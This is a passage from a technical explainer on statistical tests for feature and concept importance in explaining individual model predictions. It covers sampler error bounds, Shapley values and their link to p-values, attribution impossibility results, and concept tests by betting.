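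Separate models can also contradict each other. Suppose the predictor uses only height, and age is unrelated to every other feature, so age is unimportant for every $C$. The analyst fits one model for height given blood pressure and weight, and another for height given blood pressure, weight and age. Estimation error makes the second model's heights a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. With the mean as its statistic, $L = 1{,}000$ and a large $K$, the XRT would label age important in about 94% of runs. Using one joint model for both sides would prevent such contradictions, although that model could still misrepresent the data.

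### What a wrong sampler does to the guarantee

The p-value remains valid for the null hypothesis defined with the analyst's sampler. In the age example, the two simulated output distributions differed, although the true ones are equal. Teneggi and colleagues prove validity for the true conditional distribution by assuming that the draws come from it.

For the population-level conditional randomization test (CRT), Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2020) give a bound on the damage in *The Conditional Permutation Test for Independence While Controlling for Confounders*. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the whole column of ages given the other columns, and let $Q$ be the distribution that the analyst uses to redraw it. If the null hypothesis is true, then

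$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance.

If the real column also came from $Q$, it would be exchangeable with the redrawn columns, and the test would reject with probability at most $\alpha$. The real column comes from $P$ instead, which changes the probability of any event, including a rejection, by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$, by the definition of total variation distance.

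The distance is measured over the whole column, so small errors add up across patients. Suppose each patient's age is normally distributed given the other features, and the sampler's mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation for every patient. The distance is about 0.04 for one patient, 0.38 for 100 patients and 0.89 for 1,000. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound for 1,000 patients is 0.94, which guarantees almost nothing. A study of that size needs a much more accurate sampler, which the analyst may be able to fit on a larger set of unlabeled records.

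The bound also applies to the IRT in the random-input reading, where the patient's own value of region $j$ counts as one draw from $P$. Because there is only one such draw, the error does not accumulate. In the same example, the chance of a false rejection is at most about 0.09. The actual chance can be lower, and is about 0.06 for $f(x) = x_1$ and a sampler whose mean is a tenth of a standard deviation too low. For the inpainting model with only one possible fill, the distance is 1, so the bound does not limit the chance of a false rejection.

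The argument also works for the XRT, but the sample size $L$ takes the place of the number of patients. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the total variation distances between the simulated and true output distributions when the sampler is given $C \cup \{j\}$ and $C$. If the null hypothesis is true under the true distribution, both simulated output distributions are close to the same true one, so they are within $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ of each other. The statistic $t$ depends on $L$ draws, and so

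$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + L\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2).$$

The bound does not depend on the number of repetitions $K$, because the null statistics would be a valid comparison group for $t$ if the draws for $t$ came from the same simulated distribution as theirs. With $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.005$, the bound is 0.15 for $L = 10$ and more than 1 for $L = 100$.

An analyst who has little trust in the sampler can therefore keep $L$ small, although this reduces the test's power. The bound is hard to calculate for a real sampler, however, because the analyst does not know the true conditional distribution.

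Some tests of the population question depend less on the sampler. Reyero Lobo and colleagues construct two replacements for the tested feature. They predict the first from the other features and the second from the other features and the label, then add a residual from a randomly chosen case to each. If the tested feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, the label does not improve the prediction, and the two replacements have the same distribution. The test compares a trained model's losses on the two versions.

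For continuous features, this test requires only the conditional means, not the full conditional distribution. The p-values are valid in finite samples if the means are exact, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues also study the test with estimated means. They cite a *double robustness* property of related methods, by which either a good sampler or a good model of the label is enough to detect features that carry no further information. When explaining a single prediction, a good model of the label cannot compensate for a poor sampler, because the predictor is fixed and there is no label.

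### An important patch of empty sky

Sampler errors affected the ImageNet experiment by Burns and colleagues. In one photograph, the network gave the correct class, "airship", a probability of 0.970. This fell to 0.052 when the inpainting model replaced the airship, and to 0.811 when it replaced an arbitrary patch of sky. The one-shot feature test selected both patches.

The fill for the sky was visibly unrealistic, so the drop of 0.159 probably reflects how the network reacts to the fill, not whether it used the original sky. Burns and colleagues found that poor fills explained many of the counterintuitive selections they looked at. The test controls the share of false selections relative to the sampler, so selecting the sky is not counted as an error if the sampler tends to produce such fills.

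They point out that users can notice such problems by looking at the fills, which is harder with a method that only gives scores. They also use the fills to compare explanations. In a photograph of two impalas, their test selected the animal on the right, while LIME selected the one on the left. Replacing the impala on the right substantially lowered the probability of the correct class, while replacing the one on the left hardly changed it. They think this suggests LIME picked out something the network did not use. But the left impala may still matter when the right one is missing, just as one lesion in Case 1 matters only without the other.

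They also tested how much the selections depend on the exact position of the boxes. They moved every automatically chosen box by one pixel in each of the four diagonal directions and reran the test each time, which gave five lists of selected boxes including the original. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of boxes on both divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.749. Two lists of 50 boxes with that overlap would share about 43.

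Burns and colleagues describe this as some, but not substantial, robustness. A shift of one pixel hardly changes what a box shows, so a reader would expect nearly identical lists. Part of the difference may come from patches close to the test's cutoff, where a tiny change in the fill can reverse the decision. Repeated runs with unshifted boxes would show how much the selections vary anyway.

### Right on average, wrong for the patient

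For photographs, nobody knows the true conditional distribution, so researchers cannot measure a sampler's error directly. Wang and colleagues could measure it in simulations, where they chose the distribution and calculated the exact LUCID score of feature $x_1$. They generated 5,000 cases for each of five settings and repeated the process with 50 random seeds. The table below gives the average squared error of the estimated scores.

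| Setting | DR-BART | Adversarial forest | Subgroups | Pooled residuals | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, predictor switches between two | 0.023 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.556 | 0.006 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 4.54 |
| Spread of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$ | 0.37 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.56 | 2.01 |
| Mean of $x_1$ depends on the signs of $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0.51 | 1.29 | 78.1 | 1.60 | 80.0 |
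| Predictor with a rare jump of 20 | 0.087 | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.881 | 0.279 |

In the first setting, the features are independent, so the marginal and conditional distributions are identical. Marginal draws were more accurate than DR-BART here because DR-BART has to learn from the data that the features are independent. CLIQUE had the lowest error of all, 0.0008.

The third setting shows how a sampler can be right on average and wrong for individual patients. The predictor is $f(x) = x_1$. Feature $x_2$ is standard normal, and $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance $x_2^2$ given $x_2$. The exact score of $x_1$ is therefore

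$$x_1^2 + x_2^2.$$

A pooled-residual sampler correctly predicts a mean of 0, but takes its prediction errors from all patients together. Their overall variance is 1, so in a large sample the score becomes

$$x_1^2 + 1.$$

Both expressions average 2 over the population, so a global importance measure would show no error. But the scores can differ widely for individual patients. For a patient with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the exact score is 0.01 and the pooled score is 1. If $x_2$ is 3 instead, the exact score is 9 and the pooled score is still 1. Wang and colleagues prove that any sampler that uses the same replacement distribution for every patient has an average squared error of at least 2 in this setting, even with unlimited draws.

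In the fourth setting, $x_1$ has variance 1 around a mean of −2 if $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same sign, and around a mean of 2 if their signs differ. Again $f(x) = x_1$. A patient with $x_1 = 2$ and different signs has an exact score of 1, but marginal draws also include values around −2 and give a score of 9. The subgroup method does almost as badly because its tree splits on one feature at a time, and neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ alone predicts the mean of $x_1$.

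DR-BART had the lowest error in three of the five settings and the best average rank, but its errors are still large for some purposes. In the third setting, its average squared error of 0.37 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 on scores that average 2.

The comparison measures error against LUCID's own definition, which uses the true conditional distribution. When the correlation is 0.9, marginal draws have a large error because they estimate a different quantity. Someone who wants to know how strongly the output responds to $x_1$, whatever the value of $x_2$, could regard the marginal score as correct. The table therefore helps readers choose a sampler for conditional draws, but it cannot show that conditional draws are the right choice.

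The ranking of the samplers also changes with the number of features. When Wang and colleagues added up to 20 irrelevant features to each setting, the adversarial forest's error rose sharply, while DR-BART's stayed much more stable. They also ran simulations from an earlier study with 10 or 90 features and 3,000 cases. When $x_1$ depended linearly on one other feature, the adversarial forest's error rose from 32 with 10 features to 437 with 90, about as high as the 444 for marginal draws. DR-BART's error fell from 5.6 to 2.5. But when the mean and spread of $x_1$ changed abruptly between a few groups of cases, the subgroup method was best, with an error of 0.26 for 90 features, compared with 3.97 for DR-BART.

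An analyst with real data does not know which of these settings the data most resembles, but can still test the sampler by hiding a region whose value is known in many held-out cases, redrawing it repeatedly, and comparing the real values with the draws. If the sampler is right, the real value should exceed 90% of the draws for that case in about 10% of cases. This should also hold within groups of similar patients. Checking only the overall figure can miss errors that cancel between groups, as they do with the pooled-residual sampler.

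## What a Shapley value says about these tests

If a patient has four features, each feature has eight conditioning sets, so the explanation randomization test (XRT) can give eight different results for age. The Shapley value combines all eight into one number. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. To explain a prediction, we treat the regions as the members, and the mean output with some regions fixed as the joint earnings of those regions.

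The marginal contribution of region $j$ to the conditioning set $C$ is the change in the mean output when $j$ joins $C$:

$$\gamma_{j,C} = \mathbb E\big[f(\widetilde X_{C\cup\{j\}})\big] - \mathbb E\big[f(\widetilde X_C)\big].$$

With $n$ regions, the Shapley value of region $j$ is the weighted average

$$\phi_j = \sum_{C} w_C\,\gamma_{j,C}, \qquad w_C = \frac1n\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over all sets $C$ that leave out $j$, and $|C|$ is the number of regions in $C$. The weights add up to 1. They have a simple interpretation: fix the regions one at a time in a random order and record how much the mean output changes when it is region $j$'s turn. The average change over all orders is $\phi_j$. With four features, age is equally likely to come first, second, third or last. The empty set and the set of all other features therefore have weight 1/4 each, and the six sets in between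 have weight 1/12 each.

In every order, the changes add up to $f(x) - \mathbb E[f(X)]$, the difference between this output and the average output, so the Shapley values of all regions also sum to this difference. The Shapley value is the only rule with this property and three others: a region that never changes the mean gets zero, two regions with identical contributions get the same value, and a region's value for a sum of two predictors is the sum of its values for each.

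In the two-lesion scan from Case 1, fixing region 1 raises the mean output from 0.51 to 1 when $C$ is empty and leaves it at 1 when $C$ contains region 2. Each choice of $C$ has weight 1/2, so the Shapley value of region 1 is $(0.49 + 0)/2 = 0.245$. Region 2 has the same value by symmetry, and the two add up to $1 - 0.51 = 0.49$. The table also covers two other scans.

| Lesions in the scan | $\gamma$ of region 1, $C$ empty | $\gamma$ of region 1, $C$ = {region 2} | Shapley value of region 1 | Shapley value of region 2 |
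|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions | 0.49 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Region 1 only | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.595 | −0.105 |
| Neither | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.255 | −0.255 |

Each marginal contribution $\gamma_{j,C}$ is the difference between the means of two output distributions, and the XRT tests whether those distributions are equal. If the null hypothesis of local unimportance is true for a given $C$, the distributions are equal, so their means are equal and $\gamma_{j,C} = 0$. A nonzero Shapley value therefore implies that the null is false for at least one $C$.

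A region can have a Shapley value of zero even when the null is false. In Case 4, fixing region 1 removes all the spread in the output without changing its mean, so every contribution is zero although the null is false. Contributions can also cancel. Suppose two regions each hold a lesion with probability 1/2, independently, and the predictor outputs 0.9 for a lesion in region 1 alone, 0.3 for a lesion in region 2 alone, and 0 for both or neither. For a scan with both lesions, fixing region 1 raises the mean from 0.30 to 0.45 when $C$ is empty, but lowers it from 0.15 to 0 when $C$ contains region 2. The Shapley value of region 1 is therefore zero, although both nulls are false.

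### From a marginal contribution to a p-value

Teneggi and colleagues prove a more specific connection for predictors with outputs between 0 and 1. They take $L = 1$ and use the output itself as the statistic. Let $\Gamma$ be the difference between one output with region $j$ fixed and one independent output with it redrawn. Its mean is $\gamma$ (leaving out the subscripts). A null statistic is at least as large as $t$ exactly when $\Gamma \le 0$, so the expected p-value is

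$$\mathbb E[\hat p] = \frac{1 + K\,P(\Gamma \le 0)}{K+1}.$$

Since $\Gamma$ cannot exceed 1, the quantity $1 - \Gamma$ is never negative, and its mean is $1 - \gamma$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ is at least 1 with probability at most $m$. This gives $P(\Gamma \le 0) = P(1-\Gamma \ge 1) \le 1 - \gamma$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E[\hat p] \le 1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma.$$

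In the scan with two lesions, $\gamma = 0.49$ for the empty set. With $K = 99$, the bound and the exact expected p-value are both 0.515. The bound can be very loose for other predictors. If fixing region $j$ always moves the output from 0.30 to 0.31, every null statistic lies below $t$ and the p-value is always 0.01, but the bound is 0.99.

When $\gamma$ is negative, Teneggi and colleagues also prove a lower bound,

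$$\mathbb E[\hat p] \ge \frac{1 + K\gamma^2}{K+1}.$$

Their proof combines a tail inequality with a variance inequality, but a shorter argument gives a stronger result. The difference $\Gamma$ is at least $-1$ and is negative with probability $P(\Gamma<0)$, so its mean is at least $-P(\Gamma<0)$. Therefore $P(\Gamma \le 0) \ge |\gamma|$, and $|\gamma|$ can replace $\gamma^2$ in the bound. For $\gamma = -0.3$ and large $K$, this raises the lower bound from 0.09 to 0.3.

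### The wide middle range

At level $\alpha$ and for large $K$, these bounds imply that the expected p-value is below $\alpha$ if the contribution $\gamma$ is above $1-\alpha$, and above $\alpha$ if $\gamma$ is below $-\sqrt\alpha$. Between these limits, $\gamma$ does not determine whether the expected p-value is above or below $\alpha$.

For $\alpha = 0.05$ the limits are 0.95 and −0.22, so the uninformative range covers 59% of the possible values from −1 to 1. The stronger lower bound raises the lower limit to −0.05, which still leaves half of the values uninformative. All the contributions in the Case 1 table that could count as evidence of an increase lie in this range.

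A contribution may fall short of 0.95 even when the predictor is perfect and the signal is obvious. In one set of artificial images that Teneggi and colleagues use, each of four patches contains a cross with probability 0.159, and an image is positive if it has at least one cross. Half of the images are positive. Suppose an image has a single cross and the predictor is always right. When $C$ is empty, fixing the patch with the cross raises the mean output from 0.50 to 1. When $C$ contains the other three patches, fixing that patch raises the mean from 0.16 to 1, so the largest contribution is 0.84. With random redraws, no contribution in this design could reach 0.95.

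The limits also concern the expected p-value, which can be high even when the test often rejects the null. Suppose the output is always 0.9 when region $j$ is free, and when it is fixed, the output is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Then $\gamma = -0.5$, well below −0.22, and with $K = 99$ the expected p-value is about 0.6. But the p-value is 0.01 whenever $t = 1$, so the test correctly rejects the null in 40% of runs.

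Most of the looseness comes from ignoring $L$. The upper bound still holds if the statistic is the mean of $L$ outputs, because the difference between two such means also has mean $\gamma$ and cannot exceed 1. But it does not improve as $L$ grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that does. For $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb E[\hat p] \le \frac{1 + K e^{-L\gamma^2}}{K+1}.$$

With $K = 99$ and $\gamma = 0.49$, this is about 0.10 for $L = 10$ and 0.02 for $L = 20$. A contribution of 0.1 is enough for an expected p-value below 0.05 if $L$ is at least 321. The uninformative range therefore comes mainly from using one draw on each side.

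### A single test for all conditioning sets

People usually report the Shapley value without its separate contributions. To give this number a statistical meaning, Teneggi and colleagues define a global null hypothesis: region $j$ is unimportant for every $C$. One false null is enough to make it false. (Here "global" refers to all conditioning sets for one input, not to a population of inputs.) Their p-value for this hypothesis is twice the weighted average of the separate p-values,

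$$\hat p_j = 2\sum_C w_C\,\hat p_{j,C}.$$

The factor 2 is necessary because the plain average of valid p-values need not be valid. Suppose that in 10% of runs, two p-values lie between 0 and 0.1 and add up to exactly 0.1, and that in all other runs they are equal and lie between 0.1 and 1. Each can be uniformly distributed and therefore valid. But their average is 0.05 in 10% of runs, while a valid p-value can be 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of runs. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) describes an older result that doubling the average always gives a valid p-value, however the p-values depend on each other, and that no smaller factor works in general.

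Suppose the weighted average is at most $\alpha/2$ with probability $q$. Within any event of probability $q$, a valid p-value has a mean of at least $q/2$, because even the smallest values of a uniform quantity, those from 0 to $q$, average $q/2$. So the weighted average also has a mean of at least $q/2$ within the event that it is at most $\alpha/2$. That mean can't exceed $\alpha/2$, so $q$ is at most $\alpha$.

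Applying the upper bound to each term gives

$$\mathbb E[\hat p_j] \le 2\Big(1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\phi_j\Big).$$

With $K = 99$, the right side is below 1 only if $\phi_j$ exceeds 0.505, and below 0.05 only if $\phi_j$ exceeds about 0.985. In the scan with two lesions, $\phi_1 = 0.245$ and the bound is 1.51, which does not constrain a p-value. In Teneggi and colleagues' motivating clinical example, weight has the largest Shapley value, 0.35, and its bound is 1.31, so the clinician cannot use the bound to decide which of the four features to report. Because the values sum to at most 1, no more than one region per prediction can exceed 0.985 unless others have negative values.

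For the scan with two lesions, the combined p-value is a problem as well as the bound. When $C$ contains region 2, every output is 1, so all the statistics tie and the p-value is 1. This set has weight 1/2, so it adds 1 to the doubled average, and the test can never reject the global null, whatever $L$ is. Bonferroni's correction would work much better. With $L = 10$ and $K = 99$, the p-value for the empty set is usually 0.01, and multiplying it by the number of sets, 2, gives 0.02. An average suits evidence that is spread over many conditioning sets, but the global null can be false because of a single set.

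Doubling also protects against dependence between the p-values, which the analyst can avoid by using separate draws for every test. If two p-values are independent and uniform and have equal weights, their doubled average is at most 0.05 in only 0.125% of runs, so the test is far stricter than intended.

E-values are easier to combine. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose mean is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *E-values* explains that a weighted average of e-values is also an e-value, with no correction factor. With equal weights, an e-value of 100 for the empty set and 0 for the other set would average 50. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 0.05 under the null, so 50 would be enough to reject at the 0.05 level.

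### Which nulls a large value rules out

Teneggi and colleagues also ask what a Shapley value near 1 implies about each conditioning set $C$. No contribution can exceed 1, so if $\phi_j = 1 - \epsilon$, the contribution for a set with weight $w_C$ is at least $1 - \epsilon/w_C$, even if that set accounts for the whole shortfall $\epsilon$. For large $K$, the expected p-value for every $C$ is at most $\epsilon/\widetilde w$, where $\widetilde w$ is the smallest weight.

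With four regions, the smallest weight is $\widetilde w = 1/12$, so the Shapley value must exceed 0.917 for this bound to be below 1, and 0.996 for it to be below 0.05. With 16 regions, the smallest weight is 1/102,960, so even a Shapley value of 0.9999 would not give a guarantee that holds for every set. Teneggi and colleagues connect this to the amount of computation Shapley values require, since both problems come from the exponential number of conditioning sets.

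### Testing whether the Shapley value is zero

An analyst can use a Shapley value more directly as evidence against the global null. If the true value is not zero, the global null is false, so the analyst only has to rule out that the estimate differs from zero by chance.

1. Put the regions in a random order, and let $C$ be the regions that come before $j$.
2. Draw one completed input with $C$ and $j$ fixed and an independent one with only $C$ fixed, and subtract the second output from the first.
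3. Repeat this $M$ times and average the differences.

The random order selects each $C$ with probability $w_C$, so the differences have mean $\phi_j$. They lie between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality their average is within $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\alpha)/M}$ of $\phi_j$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For the value of 0.245 in Case 1, about 500 pairs are enough for the 95% interval to exclude zero with probability at least 95%. This takes 1,000 runs of the predictor, the same as a single XRT with $L = 10$ and $K = 99$. The interval also bounds the size of the value, and it works for negative values. It cannot detect a change in spread alone, or contributions that cancel.

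Rejecting the global null remains a weak conclusion, because the model may not use the region. In Case 2, the predictor uses only region 2, but region 1 has four times the Shapley value of region 2 when the input is $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$. Fixing region 1 first raises the mean output from 0 to 1.6, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.8. Fixing region 2 first raises the mean by 1, and fixing it second lowers the mean by 0.6, so its value is 0.2.

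### Large negative values

When a Shapley value is near −1, the lower bound from Teneggi and colleagues implies that the expected p-values are large for every conditioning set $C$, so one should not expect to reject any of the nulls. They conclude that the region does not contribute to the output distribution for any $C$.

The first statement is right about their one-sided test, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a scan has a marker in region 1 with probability 0.01, independently of the other regions. Region 1 alone determines the predictor's output, which is 0 if the marker is present and 1 otherwise. If the scan being explained has the marker, then for every $C$, fixing region 1 lowers the mean output from 0.99 to 0, so its Shapley value is −0.99.

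The XRT of $f$ always gives a p-value of 1 here, because $t = 0$ and no null statistic can be lower. If the analyst replaces $f$ with $1-f$, then $t = 1$, and a null statistic reaches 1 with probability only 0.01. With $L = 1$ and $K = 99$, the expected p-value is 0.02, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level in more than 99% of runs. The Shapley value changes from $-0.99$ to $0.99$, and the bound for the global null becomes 0.04. A large negative Shapley value is therefore as strong evidence of importance as a large positive one, as long as the analyst tests for decreases, which Teneggi and colleagues recommend doing with $1-f$.

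### Infected cells in blood smears

The blood-smear experiment described under Case 1 shows how Shapley values and p-values relate for a real network. It uses BBBC041, a public collection of 1,425 microscope images. Teneggi and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, to detect trophozoites. The training set had 589 positive and 608 negative images. They used quadrants as regions because exact Shapley values for individual pixels would take too long to compute.

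In the image with one infected cell, the quadrant containing it has a Shapley value near 1, in line with its eight rejections. In the image with two infected quadrants, each has a value of about 0.5, because the output jumps from about 0 to about 1 when the first infected quadrant enters, and each of the two comes first in half of all orders. A value of 0.5 gives a bound of about 1 for the global null, even though half of the separate tests for one of these quadrants reject. For this reason, Teneggi and colleagues call the Shapley value suboptimal for testing and suggest looking for better ways to combine the p-values.

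The value near 1 depends on their filler, the average training image. The network's output for that image was about 0, so the output could rise by almost 1 in total. If the filler were instead drawn at random from a collection in which half the images are positive, the total rise would be only about 0.5.

We can estimate the difference by treating the quadrants like the artificial patches above, with independent infections and a perfect predictor. The only infected quadrant then contributes on average 0.50, 0.59, 0.71 and 0.84 when added to sets of zero, one, two and three other quadrants, so its Shapley value is 0.66. The bound on the p-value for the global null is about 0.68, so even the clearest image in the study would no longer be significant using this bound. The three uninfected quadrants would each have a Shapley value of about −0.05.

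### What a constant filler does to the p-values

The test has the same problem with a constant filler as with an inpainting model that has only one possible fill. The p-value is $1/(K+1)$ if fixing the region raises the output at all and 1 otherwise, regardless of the size of the increase or the choice of $L$.

This makes it hard to explain why Teneggi and colleagues found no rejections for an uninfected region in the image with 16 regions. A trained network's output would normally change at least slightly when a patch of real blood smear replaces the average image. If the output rose from 0.00010 to 0.00011 for just one of the 32,768 sets, the test as they define it would give the smallest possible p-value and reject. So either the output fell or stayed exactly the same for every set, or the computation ignored small differences. It would ignore them if it used $1-\gamma$ instead of the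 p-value, as they do when they measure power on the artificial images.

They explain the absence of rejections by saying that adding a region without an infected cell does not change the output distribution, whatever $C$ contains. This is reasonable when the filler is free of infection. But with random draws, fixing an uninfected region lowers the chance of a positive output whenever $C$ contains no infected cell, as in the scans without lesions in Case 1. These nulls would be false, and the test of $1-f$ could reject them.

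### What attributions cannot reveal near an input

The discussion so far covers what a Shapley value implies about output distributions, but many users have a different question, such as whether a patient's risk score would fall if the patient lost a little weight. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of explanation methods cannot answer such questions in general.

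The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores sum to $f(x) - \mathbb E[f(X)]$. It is *linear* if, whenever the predictor is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values with marginal draws have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the predictor's gradients along a path from a baseline input to $x$.

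Suppose a user wants to distinguish two ways in which the output might respond to feature $j$ within a small interval around $x_j$, with the other features fixed. The user sees only the scores. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognizing the second, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss also achieves equality. The theorem requires some of the baseline data to lie outside the interval and the class of possible models to include simple piecewise linear functions there. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

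The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose a predictor reads only weight and its prediction for a patient of 90 kg is 0.5. In one version, the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6 between 85 and 95 kg, and in another it falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose also that the predictions outside this interval can be adjusted so that both versions average 0.3 over the population. By completeness, weight then gets an attribution of $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ in both. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for every pair of local behaviours and every value of the attribution.

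They obtain a similar result for an average over very simple models. For $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $n \ge 2$, a standard normal $a$ and the input $x = 1$, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. The condition is that $X^n$ has a mean between 0.5 and 1. (Their calculation also takes the mean of $X$ to be 0, which the statement of the result does not mention.)

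Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections, and explained 20 test inputs for each network. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

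"Local" means something different in these hypotheses than in the null hypothesis of local unimportance. For Bilodeau and colleagues, a local question concerns small changes to one feature of $x$. The XRT also concerns a single input, but it compares that input with all plausible replacements, including distant ones. If a score is constant between 85 and 95 kg but lower for lighter patients, small changes to a 90 kg patient's weight do not affect the score, but the patient's weight is still important in the sense of the XRT.

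The reverse can also happen. The section on randomization tests described a predictor that returns the fractional part of a sum of uniform regions. Its output changes with every small change in region 1. But when $C$ is empty, the output is uniformly distributed whether or not region 1 is fixed, so region 1 is unimportant. A test of one hypothesis therefore cannot replace a test of the other.

The theorem also does not directly cover Shapley values with conditional draws, which Teneggi and colleagues use in their bounds. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for these values but leave it to future work because it would need a different proof. Case 2 shows why. Its predictor is a sum that does not involve region 1, so a linear method must give region 1 a score of zero, but the region's conditional Shapley value is 0.8. If the regions are independent, conditional and marginal draws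 are the same and the theorem applies.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about small changes by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If the output cannot change too steeply, enough random queries near $x$ will detect any sensitivity above a chosen size with probability as close to 1 as desired. In their example with ten features, roughly 20,000 queries detect an output change of more than 1% in over 90% of cases, with no false alarms.

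## Testing concepts instead of regions, one draw at a time

A radiologist reviewing a model's malignancy score for a lung nodule may want to know whether the score depended on *spiculation*, the spikes that radiate from the edge of some nodules. Spiculation is a property of the nodule's shape, not a fixed patch of pixels, so testing patches doesn't answer this question. In their conference paper *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, Teneggi and Sulam therefore test *concepts*, which are properties a user can name. Their tests proceed one draw at a time and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

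### Scoring a concept

Many image models work in two stages. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a representation $h$, a list of numbers (768 of them in one model that Teneggi and Sulam use), and a classifier $g$ turns $h$ into the output. The predictor is therefore $f(x) = g(h)$. A concept is a vector $c_j$ with as many entries as $h$, and its score for the image is the projection

$$z_j = \langle c_j, h\rangle,$$

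the sum of the products of matching entries. If both vectors have length 1, the score lies between −1 and 1. For example, $h = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $c_j = (1, 0, 0)$ give a score of 0.6.

Researchers used to need images labelled with a concept to find its vector. Vision-language models such as CLIP have a second encoder that places text in the same space as images, so encoding the word "stripes" gives a vector for stripes. A physician, a patient and a regulator can therefore each test their own list of concepts on the same model. However, the vector for "spiculation" may not measure spiculation, particularly in a general-purpose model, and Teneggi and Sulam list this among the limitations of their method.

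Teneggi and Sulam prove that, for a linear classifier with output $\langle w, h\rangle$, whether $w$ is perpendicular to $c_j$ does not determine whether the output and the concept score are independent. Suppose the representations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the output is the first coordinate and the concept score is the second. Then $w$ and $c_j$ are perpendicular, but an output of 0.9 limits the concept score to between −0.44 and 0.44. Teneggi and Sulam also construct a case in which the vectors are not perpendicular but the output and the concept score are independent.

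Another common approach, the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), trains a new linear classifier on the concept scores and uses each concept's coefficient as its importance. The coefficients explain the new classifier instead of the one in use.

### The null hypothesis for concepts

The conditioning set $C$ now contains concepts, and the null hypothesis of local unimportance becomes

$$g(\widetilde H_{C\cup\{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} g(\widetilde H_C), \qquad \widetilde H_C \sim P(H \mid Z_C = z_C),$$

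where $z_C$ denotes the image's scores for the concepts in $C$. Suppose $j$ is spiculation and $C$ contains only size. The right side is the distribution of malignancy scores among scans with the same size score as this one. The left side is the distribution among those that also have the same spiculation score. Nobody has to generate new scans, because the classifier needs only a representation.

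Fixing concepts leaves more room for variation than fixing regions. Twenty concept scores cannot determine 768 numbers, so the output usually stays random even when $C$ contains every other concept on the list. This avoids the problem that occurred with regions, where the test compared a distribution with a single number.

It also removes the one situation in which a false null hypothesis showed that the predictor used the region. Suppose the classifier relies on the nodule's density, which is not on the list, and dense nodules tend to be spiculated. Spiculation can then be important given all the other listed concepts, even if the classifier doesn't use it. The radiologist can learn from the test whether spiculation carries information about the score, but not whether the classifier used it.

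### Drawing representations

Teneggi and Sulam draw from a store of real images whose representations and concept scores are known:

1. Give each stored image a weight that is larger the more closely its scores for the concepts in $C$ match the observed ones, and pick one image at random by weight.
2. Keep the observed scores for the concepts in $C$. For the other concepts, take the picked image's scores and add a little random noise.
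3. Find the stored image whose scores are closest to this combined list, and use its representation.

The third step ensures that the classifier receives only representations of real images. But the image this step finds may not have the required scores for the concepts in $C$, so the draws are only approximately conditional.

How closely an image must match to get much weight also matters. Teneggi and Sulam set the weights so that the effective number of images, a measure of how many images share the weight, is 2,000. One of their datasets, Imagenette, has 9,469 training images in ten classes, so 2,000 is about the number of images in two classes.

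Keeping this number fixed can also make the two sides of the comparison inconsistent. Suppose the sampler weights the 2,000 closest images equally and the concepts are independent. With one concept in $C$, these images cover about 21% of that concept's distribution. If $j$ is fixed too, they cover about 46% of each concept's distribution, since $0.46^2 \approx 0.21$. The concept in $C$ then varies more than before, which can change the output distribution even if $j$ carries no information. In the examples that Teneggi and Sulam plot, fixing a concept unrelated to the class left the distribution unchanged, so this effect may be small in practice.

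### Betting against a null hypothesis

The explanation randomization test (XRT) fixes the number of draws in advance, and its p-value is invalid if the analyst keeps drawing until it is small. *Testing by betting* allows the analyst to stop at any time. A bettor starts with a wealth of $W_0 = 1$ and bets against the null hypothesis in each round $t$. The wealth changes by the rule

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1 + \lambda_t \kappa_t),$$

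where the stake $\lambda_t$ is the fraction of the wealth at risk and the payoff $\kappa_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The bettor must choose the stake and the rule for the payoff before seeing the round's draw. The game is fair if, under the null hypothesis, the payoff has mean 0 whatever happened in earlier rounds.

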